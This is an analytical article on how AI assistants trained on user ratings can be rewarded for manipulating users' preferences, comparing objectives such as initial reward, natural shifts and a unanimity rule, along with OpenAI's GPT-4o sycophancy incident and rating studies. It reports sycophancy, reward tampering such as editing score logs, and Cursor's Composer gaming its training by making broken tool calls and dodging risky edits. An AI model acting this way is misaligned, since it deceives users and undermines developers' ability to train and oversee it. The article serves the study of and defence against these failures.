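| Objective | Expose Bob every day | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 100 + 100 = **100** | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final reward | 100 + 100 + 100 = **300** | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
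| Initial reward | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = **30** |

Real-time reward favours converting Bob only if the interaction lasts at least three days. Final reward favours it even if the interaction lasts a single day, because the converted Bob rates his conversion 100 in retrospect. Initial reward never favours converting him, however long the interaction lasts.

Real-time reward is also flawed because it adds scores from different versions of a person as if they were on the same scale. Suppose someone rates inaction 5 and influence 0 at first, but rates inaction 25 and influence 20 after being influenced. Both versions prefer inaction. But over two steps, influencing the person once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25, while doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, so the system influences them against the wishes of both versions.

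Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the two riskier objectives. Training a recommender on long-run engagement roughly maximizes real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. RLHF for chatbots can be seen as a form of final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading all of it, when it has already affected them. Developers come closer to initial reward if they learn a user's wishes once and then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. These comparisons are loose because they assume, among other things, that the system can infer a person's state from the situation.

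### Preference lock-in

Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts out disliking conspiracy material. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences, the best policy would be to expose him every day. If he then returned to his earlier views, the system would try to convert him again, because it would still score outcomes by his recorded preferences. Recording his preferences again every few months would not necessarily prevent this preference lock-in, since if the system has kept Bob in one state, he will ask to stay there.

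In a less extreme case, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Lock-in can also involve preventing change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in a cooking game, where players put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter. The person initially enjoys only the deliveries, but doing either job makes them like it more. Putting a single onion in a pot would move half of their preference to onions. A robot maximizing initial reward therefore has a reason to keep the person away from the onions, even when using one would improve the team's score. A robot maximizing real-time reward has a reason to push the person toward onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, which gives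 someone who loves onions more to enjoy. It might block the plates until the person starts handling onions.

*Current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues analysed as a defence against reward tampering, raises the same problem for an agent's own reward function. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. In their running example, an agent in a small grid earns a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses one for each rock. The grid contains one diamond and three rocks. If the agent rewrote the rule so that rocks also earned a point each, delivering everything would score 4, compared with 1 for delivering only the diamond. But the agent judges this plan by the current rule, under which the same deliveries score −2, so it has no reason to rewrite the rule.

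An agent of this kind that foresees changes to its reward function will try to preserve the current one, because its later self would otherwise stop pursuing its present aims. If the function represents a user's wishes, the agent has a reason to stop the user from revising them. A second variant plans as though the function will never change, which removes the incentive to preserve it as well as the incentive to tamper with it. At each step $t$, it chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

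$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_k,a_k)$$

and at the next step it plans again with whatever preferences the user then has.

This would make lock-in less severe. If Bob recovered his earlier views by chance, the system would not expose him again. But it would keep exposing him as long as he remained a convert, so it would not help him recover. It would also adopt any preferences it had changed by accident, which a fixed record of the user's earlier wishes is meant to prevent.

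### Influence that survives anyway

A system can have a reason to change a user's preferences even when it is judged only by the preferences the user started with. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. A life of poetry scores well by his initial preferences, so the best policy is to encourage him to write and to keep encouraging him. The poet he becomes would rate every step at −10, but this doesn't change the result because only his initial preferences count.

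The change in Derek's preferences is a side effect of giving him what he asked for, but an assistant can also change someone's preferences in order to satisfy the original ones. Suppose a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. Once anxious, he scores this outcome at −5, because he misses his new target and also worries about it. By his original preferences, the outcome scores 0, better than the −1 for drinking one unit, so an assistant that maximizes initial reward would make him anxious.

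The scheme removes the incentive to change users' preferences to get better scores from the changed user, but it still leaves an incentive to change them whenever the changed user will behave in ways the original user would have liked.

### Preferences as they would have become

Designers can reduce lock-in by scoring each step according to the preferences the user would have had by then without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward:

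$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \text{no system})\; R_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

The probability accounts for uncertainty about how the person would have changed. If Charlie would have questioned his unhealthy thoughts by the spring anyway, the chatbot's replies in the spring have to satisfy a Charlie who questions those thoughts. But if he would have needed the chatbot's help to do so, the objective doesn't reward the chatbot for helping him. It doesn't help Derek either, because he would have gone on dreaming of poetry without the chatbot.

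Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022 to protect "delicate" state such as a user's beliefs and preferences, are closely related. The delicate part of the world can also include things that the law forbids anyone to steer, such as some market prices. Let $Z_{\bar a}$ be the values the delicate part would have taken after some default action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing. Training then scores an action $a$ by

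$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,]$$

where $U$ is the total reward. In other words, the designers calculate the consequences of $a$ as though it had left the user's preferences on their default course. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. In the holiday example, Plan B would lose its three points for flattery, but the errors in rating Plans A and C would remain.

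Carroll and colleagues group this method with natural shifts, but the two give different results for the man who drinks too little. The natural shifts reward scores what he actually drinks, so making him anxious still increases the reward. A path-specific calculation that treated his target as delicate would hold it at two units and predict that he goes on drinking one, so making him anxious would not increase the reward. Derek is harder to protect because his assistant can get him writing without first changing what he wants, and the calculation leaves out the aversion that follows.

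The method is safe only if accidental changes to people's preferences seldom turn out badly. Carroll and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper's own simulated recommender suggests many real settings do not meet this condition.

The calculation also needs a good model of the user, because no experiment can measure a path-specific effect that extends beyond a single step. The same user would have to respond to the action and also keep the preferences they would have had without it, so designers have to estimate either the response or the preferences.

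### Estimating and penalizing shifts in a recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this from the kind of data that companies already have, namely what a recommender showed people and what they chose. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's preferences at the next step.
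2. A fixed formula for how preferences lead to choices converts this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick. Training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
3. To test a new recommender, the trained network stands in for the user. The recommender offers some items, the network picks one, the pick joins the history and the cycle repeats.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with the true preferences only in a simulation. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle, and all users' preferences started near 130 degrees. The users gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected to see, following a rule borrowed from an economic model. Their choices were less random in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving their preferences there. The network trained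 on 7,500 histories of ten steps each and predicted preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

The researchers approximated natural change as the shift in preferences when a recommender showed items at random. They then trained recommenders on the sum of three equally weighted scores, which measured how well the chosen items suited the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed naturally. The table compares these penalized recommenders with ordinary ones trained only on engagement. Recommenders of both kinds were either myopic or optimized over a long horizon by reinforcement learning.

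| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement by drawing users into one region of the circle, where they chose items they would not have cared for earlier. The myopic recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to their initial and natural ones.

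The penalized recommender trained on the sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is expected. The drop in engagement is more informative. It was about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight, and it left engagement lower than the ordinary myopic recommender achieved. A company that earns money from engagement would have to value the protection highly to accept that loss.

These recommenders trained with direct access to the simulated users. In a more practical test, a penalized recommender trained entirely against the learned network and then behaved well with the simulated users. Its sum was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized recommender trained the same way. The network overestimated the sum for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender in the table, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalized one.

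The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation of users, and they acknowledge that real users' preferences change in more complicated ways. The experiment shows that designers could in principle estimate and limit preference shifts using only records of users' choices, but it did not measure how large such shifts are on any real platform.

### Finding out what people wanted

Judging by earlier preferences requires finding out what they were, which is difficult even if everyone agrees that they should count. The recommender study used histories from users who had already interacted with earlier recommenders, as a real company's users would have. The "initial" preferences in such data are therefore only the first ones recorded. Someone who has used assistants for years may have no preferences that the assistants haven't influenced.

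Asking users directly what they want can shape their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. More people favour a medical treatment when a description gives the survival rate than when it gives the equivalent death rate, and people's preferences can differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If the assistant itself asks the questions and its later rewards depend on the answers, it also has a reason to steer the user towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

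Users have several kinds of preference that could be recorded. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and general values. On the same evening, Alice may want a burger, intend to lose weight and think of herself as someone who keeps promises. Records of clicks and purchases mostly capture momentary wants, whereas an interview is more likely to capture goals. A user may also have no earlier preference about something they first hear of from the assistant.

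People who know how a system will use their answers may exaggerate. For example, under real-time reward, Bob could protect himself by rating his first exposure at −10,000 instead of −100. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation has no natural end. Initial reward avoids the problem because only one version of Bob gives scores. A recorded preference can still be mistaken, though, as the user's admiration for Plan C was.

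Better interviews, more varied data and independent interviewers could reduce these difficulties, but they would not settle which version of a person should decide. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every version's preferences and exactly how each action would change them, and they still find no objective that works in every case.

### Eight objectives and a unanimity rule

In a comparison of eight objectives on a handful of small examples, each objective either rewarded influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that it often ruled out doing anything.

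| Objective | Whose preferences set the scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Rewards changes that raise later scores |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores any objection the user had before changing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
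| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's at the present step, with no regard for later steps | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designers choose | Designers must choose correctly, and influence can still pay |
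| Unanimity | Those of every version the user could become | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is their own proposal. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a version of the person in state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$. A policy is acceptable only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every reachable state } \theta$$

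so every version that the system could bring about must like the policy at least as much as inaction. Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it could not improve for any version without making it worse for another. The rule never has to compare one version's scores with another's, which avoids the problem of different scales.

The rule allows some useful influence. Taylor, for instance, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think either is better than staying undecided, so the assistant may encourage either one. For Bob, however, the rule permits only inaction, because the unconverted Bob objects to any exposure. A system that could change someone in more ways must avoid objections from more versions of that person.

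Unanimity can also permit influence that looks doubtful. For the man who drinks too little, the rule selects the policy that makes him anxious, a case Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess. The rule probably selects this policy because every version of him would rather drink two units than one. Each version is equally anxious whichever amount it is judging, so anxiety doesn't affect the comparison. No version judges whether it would want to become more anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express preferences about moving between states, and adding them would be an obvious improvement.

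The failure of these eight objectives does not prove that another would fail. The examples are tiny, and some of the judgments depend on the researchers' own view of what is desirable. Carroll and colleagues are also fairly hopeful that the problem can be handled in practice, because people manage to help friends and children with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

### Which changes are legitimate, and who decides

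Carroll and colleagues argue that scores alone will never be enough. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would accept nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

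The difference must therefore come from something outside the scores, possibly from how the change comes about. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not act in ways expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. This would rule out converting Bob with false conspiracy theories, but it would allow the trainer to nudge Diana without misleading her. It would also stop an assistant from soothing Alice by falsely telling her that her diet is harmless. They confine the rule to questions of fact, so it doesn't settle whether Derek should become a poet. The rule would also allow manipulation through carefully selected true statements, like the crash stories that keep the traveller off a plane, unless it also counted the false impression they leave.

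Another approach is to ask the person, but the timing matters. In the debate about "nudging", or steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can produce that approval, and suggests that people should agree both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues say their unanimity rule generalizes Pettigrew's condition.

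Requiring agreement before and after works well for Taylor and rightly rules out what happens to Bob. It is less convincing for Diana, who can veto exercise every evening when she is tired. One remedy is to ask her at a calmer moment whether the trainer may overrule her later. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. But advance instructions let a user's earlier preferences override their later ones, so they need an expiry date or a way for the user to withdraw them, ideally one that takes more than a moment's temptation to use.

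Letting designers choose the authoritative version has the opposite problem. They might pick a calm, well-informed version of Diana that has never existed and then claim to know what she would want. Such judgements are sometimes unavoidable. Kanwal and Tran note that public health services deliberately try to change preferences that stem from addiction or misinformation, and that schools try to instil fairness and self-control. But those institutions answer to courts, parents or voters. A company that sells an assistant may profit from a particular change in its users, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

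### An influence budget

Since neither banning influence nor approving each change in advance seems workable, Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting the amount. They compare a policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$ by measuring how far apart the user's average preferences would be under the two:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between preferences. The policy is acceptable only if

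$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ at every step } t$$

where $B$ is the total budget over the period from 0 to $T$, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one time. Unlike the unanimity rule, the budget leaves room for an assistant to introduce its user to new music or a different way of cooking without obtaining the consent of every person the user might become.

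Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a restriction on how quickly preferences may shift, but their formula restricts the size of the gap, so an assistant could reach the maximum gap in a single step. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much $\Delta$ can grow from one step to the next.

The first limit counts a lasting change again at every step. If an assistant moves its user 0.2 units from the baseline in the first week and the user stays there, the total reaches 10 units after 50 weeks. In a long enough relationship, the total would exceed any fixed maximum, even if the user had been glad of the change all along.

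Averaging can also hide influence. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to push someone towards either of two political extremes. The average of the two outcomes may be the moderate position the person would have held anyway, in which case $\Delta$ is zero. Measuring the distance between the full ranges of outcomes, rather than their averages, would fix this.

A budget limits the size of a change but not its direction. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other requirements, including the rule about factual errors and a test of whether the person endorses the outcome at the end. If Bob had been converted, he would pass the endorsement test, so the budget and the factual rule would have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point for research and report no experiments.

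The choice of baseline also decides much of what counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and, in education, a human tutor, who would also change what a pupil cares about. An AI system that awakens an interest in mathematics may use almost none of the budget when compared with the tutor, but the same lessons could exceed it when compared with no teaching at all. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone already on a harmful course, such as an addiction, because helping that person means moving them away from it.

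## The schemes applied to an assistant trained on user ratings

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because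 users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

Ratings also helped the update get released. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. A safer training signal alone would not have fixed this, because the company would still have chosen between versions by how much users liked them.

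OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with a user like Alice, who is still satisfied months later because her assistant has changed what satisfies her.

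### What users reward, at the time and later

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

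They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average interaction, for all three kinds of risk. When the conversation showed that harm had happened, users who had acted on the assistant's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, and many said they regretted what they had done. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the assistant above average.

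The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since expressions of regret helped identify these cases. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. Someone who has accepted a conspiracy theory has no reason to mark down the assistant that confirmed it, so waiting longer for the rating would not help unless they found out the truth.

These data can't separate error from influence. Many users arrived looking for confirmation, and a thumbs-up from them may only show what they already wanted. But in most conversations with a risk of false beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on, as one would expect if the assistant's earlier replies were affecting how users judged the later ones.

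Experimental evidence on how much flattery raises user ratings is more mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, to discuss policy questions or to get comments on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

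The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time when a simulated user pushed back on its answers to factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most agreeable one. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The agreeable versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. These results are compatible with the 9% advantage if users mainly mark down disagreement and give little extra credit for flattery beyond what they are used to. Training on such ratings would still make a model less accurate, but might not make it more and more flattering.

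Only one of these studies followed people for weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. Those given an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, but their other ratings of the sessions, including how helpful they were, stayed flat or fell slightly. If the AI had made users more lenient in general, those ratings should have risen too.

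Their preferences did seem to change. On a seven-point scale, they were 0.37 points closer than the neutral group to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). The AI kept no memory between conversations and did not learn from ratings, so a system that did both might have had larger effects.

### How developers use ratings now

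Meta has become more cautious about training directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the company's social chatbots, tuned to keep people engaged on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also built models that predicted users' reactions, but judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

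One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often saying something flattering. Another was that they seldom reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer later. The prediction models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply. In one generation, the score from a reward model trained on user traffic rose sharply while engagement in the live test fell. Meta now uses the predicted reactions only to help choose which sample replies to train on.

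By contrast, the company behind the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In a live test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. The training system discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. At Meta, chatbots that Han and colleagues trained to attract hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Composer asked too many questions and the Meta chatbots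 too few, and in both cases the reward had little to do with whether the user needed to be asked.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will notice when it fails. This argument is good for code, which either stays in the project or gets removed, but weaker for personal advice, because the user may never find out that the advice was bad.

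### Five routes through one assistant

Suppose the holiday assistant serves many users, asks them to score its messages from 1 to 10, and is retrained weekly on the scores. Its influence could raise those scores in five ways.

The assistant might alter the feedback channel by editing the log of scores, or by asking for a score only after giving the user good news. Composer's broken tool calls are a mild real example, because the model's own output determined whether a failure counted. Everitt and colleagues would probably call this exploiting a badly written rule rather than tampering, but the remedy is similar, because the developer has to stop the system's behaviour from determining which feedback reaches training.

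A compliment from the assistant may make the user more lenient and raise every score they give that day. Meta's finding about earlier turns suggests that a user's good mood can carry over to the next rating, although it might also mean that good conversations tend to stay good.

The assistant can persuade the user that Plan B is a good answer by sending it with a convincing argument that nothing better is available. This takes only one message, and that message gets the higher score.

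*Shifting preferences over weeks.* The assistant gets its user to like resorts that are easy to book by suggesting them repeatedly, which makes later suggestions easier to get right.

When an assistant is retrained on ratings from users it has already influenced, their changed tastes affect the next round of scores, even if nothing rewarded the assistant for changing them. Developers have a commercial reason to retrain on recent conversations. When Nie and colleagues trained on prompts from their newest model's conversations instead of older ones, their measure of how deeply users engaged rose by 10.6%. Meta's use of separate annotators gives some protection because the annotators' tastes don't depend on those conversations.

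The verdicts in the table below are based on analysis rather than measurement. "Blocked" means that training no longer rewards the influence, though it may still happen by accident. "Narrowed" means that training still rewards some forms of it, and "open" means that the scheme does little to stop it. The table gives each verdict, then the assumption that determines it.

| Route | Approval-directed agent | Decoupled approval | MONA | Pre-interaction preferences | Scalable oversight |
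|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the channel | Blocked, if the agent predicts the user's considered view and not the logged score | Blocked, if tampering shifts all ratings equally | Narrowed, if tampering takes several steps | Blocked, if the assistant cannot reach the record or the scoring | Open, unless someone also secures the log |
| Making the user lenient | Blocked, if the user would judge a neutral description beforehand | Blocked, if the leniency covers all messages equally | Narrowed, if the leniency mainly lifts later ratings | Blocked, if someone else applies the user's recorded preferences | Narrowed, if users discount flattery once a critic points it out |
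| Persuading the user about this answer | Narrowed, if reflection exposes weak arguments | Open, unless raters see only neutral descriptions | Open, unless better oversight catches it | Open, unless a separate judge checks the facts | Narrowed, if the rater can check claims independently |
| Shifting preferences over weeks | Blocked, if only the present judgement counts | Blocked, if nothing selects for later ratings | Blocked, if approval precedes results and nothing selects for later ratings | Narrowed, because changing the user can still serve the old preferences | Open, unless the new preference rests on a mistake |
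| Retraining on influenced users | Open, unless the agent predicts an earlier version of the user | Open, unless past influence raised all ratings equally | Open, unless uninfluenced people give the approval | Blocked, if someone recorded the preferences before any exposure | Open, unless the influence left only false beliefs |

None of the schemes stops a chatbot from persuading users that a single answer is good, which is also the easiest way for it to manipulate them. The condition that nothing selects for later ratings is hard to meet while developers use live tests to choose between versions, as Meta did in seven-day trials that measured engagement.

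### Telling influence from error

A developer who sees high ratings needs to know which problem they reflect before choosing a remedy. One way to find out is to have two groups score the same output. The exposed raters have used the assistant for some time, and the unexposed raters never have. A trusted reference supplies the value that the output deserves. The average scores then give

$$\text{influence} = \bar R_{\text{exposed}} - \bar R_{\text{unexposed}}, \qquad \text{error} = \bar R_{\text{unexposed}} - V_{\text{reference}}$$

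Suppose the assistant has spent a month telling people how hard it is to find a good holiday, and both groups of raters then read a plain description of Plan B. If exposed raters give it 7, unexposed raters give it 4 and the reference score is 4, the influence is 3 and the error is 0. A critic would have nothing to correct, so the developer should look at the schemes that remove the reward for influence. For Plan C, which includes an impossible connection, the exposed, unexposed and reference scores might be 6, 6 and 2. The influence would then be 0 and the error 4, so a critic with a timetable would be the better remedy.

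The developer should assign people to the groups at random. Existing customers would make a poor exposed group because those who disliked the assistant have left, which would raise the average score even if the assistant had changed nobody. The raters shouldn't know which system wrote the output, because loyalty to a familiar product could affect the result.

It helps to have raters score several kinds of output. If exposed raters score everything 3 points higher, the assistant has made them generally lenient, and decoupled approval should cancel the effect. If they add 3 points only to plans in the assistant's usual style, the assistant has changed their taste or their beliefs about such plans, and decoupling will not be enough.

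Three studies have each done part of this test, but none of them combines all three scores. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who had talked with a model with people who had read static cards, but they measured beliefs and choices, not scores for a common output. Nie and colleagues had some annotators chat with the bots and others judge finished conversations, but the two groups did not score the same replies. For the reference score, Naveed and Fain used a language model to grade the participants' emails without telling it which version of the assistant had helped. The grades showed no significant difference in final quality between the versions, although users had rated the accuracy-first version as less satisfying.

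The test would miss several things.

- If the flattery is in the message itself, unexposed raters read it too. Plan B with its sales talk might score 7, 7 and 4, and the test would report 3 points of error. Having a further group score a neutral description of the same plan would help to reveal the persuasion.
- Researchers who collect scores on their own forms will not notice an assistant that edits the official log. They would have to compare the two sets of records.
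- Truly unexposed people may be hard to find. If both groups have spent years with similar assistants, they may have changed in the same way, and the difference between them would be zero.
- A few susceptible users can disappear in the average. If the assistant adds 3 points to the scores of 2% of people, as could happen with the targeting in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the average rises by only 0.06.

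The last problem can make the test very expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If $\sigma$ is 2, a difference of half a point needs about 250 people per group, but a difference of 0.06 needs more than 17,000. It would be more practical to look for unusually large changes in individual scores, or to test groups that the developer already suspects are vulnerable.

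Influence is not always manipulation, either. Scores of 6, 5 and 6 for Plan A, for example, would mean that the assistant had corrected an error. When value depends on preferences that have changed, as with Alice's dinner, the reference itself is open to dispute.

### Combining the schemes

Since each scheme leaves some routes open, a careful developer would use several together. For the holiday assistant, the process might look like this:

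1. Before the user's first conversation, someone other than the assistant records what the user wants from a holiday.
2. The assistant drafts a message. A critic checks its factual claims against timetables and prices that the assistant cannot edit.
3. A rater who has never dealt with the assistant reads a neutral description of the message and the critic's findings. The rater scores it by the user's recorded preferences, before anyone knows how the user will respond.
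4. Training credits the message with that score alone.
5. The developer chooses between versions of the assistant using similar raters and independent facts, instead of the number of users who stay.

The critic reduces error, the short horizon removes the reward for influencing users to give higher ratings later, and the outside rater keeps users whom the assistant has changed from determining its reward. Decoupling would add little here, because the message sent never reaches the rater. It is more useful where users rate the assistant and the developer can't afford other raters. Outside ratings would be expensive, so a developer would probably collect them for a small sample of messages and train a reward model to predict the rest. The assistant could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

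Some of the parts conflict, most clearly over hindsight. Hindsight removes errors like the 6 for Plan C but makes approval depend on outcomes.

Suppose the assistant can open the conversation either by asking about the budget or by warning that most trips go badly this year. In this example, with invented numbers, the user immediately rates the question 5 or the warning 3. The user then takes the same trip in either case. After the warning, the trip is a pleasant surprise, and the user later rates the warning 7. Without the warning, the trip is only as good as expected, and the user later rates the question 6. The later ratings reverse the order, so training on them favours lowering people's expectations.

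Farquhar and colleagues argue that for very capable future systems, rating actions in advance will be safer than the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues. They would leave errors within a single step to scalable oversight. The case for rating in advance is weaker for a shopping chatbot that talks to each customer once, because the immediate error is large, as the experiment by Liang and colleagues showed, and the chatbot has little time to change anyone. It grows stronger the longer an assistant stays with its users. The thumbs data from Claude suggest that hindsight does not correct false beliefs that users never notice.

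A compromise is to use outcomes to improve forecasts instead of scoring the messages that led to them. Railway records from thousands of earlier trips could teach the critic that 12-minute connections usually fail, and the rater could then mark Plan C down in advance. This works as long as the outcomes are facts such as missed connections. If the critic learned from users' satisfaction instead, it would also learn that pessimistic warnings lead to satisfied travellers.

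Explanations raise a similar difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The critic could pass on only the claims it has verified, but this would leave out good reasons that nobody can check.

An assistant can use what it knows about a user to help them, but also to manipulate them. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Raters who have never met the user avoid the assistant's influence, but they depend on a written record that will leave out much about the user's preferences and circumstances.

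The developer can reduce preference lock-in by letting the user change the record, through a form or a person that the assistant does not control. But the assistant may have caused some of the changes the user asks for. The developer could compare users' changes with those requested by a randomly chosen group who had spent the year without the assistant. If both groups' preferences had moved about as far in the same direction, the assistant would probably not be the main cause.
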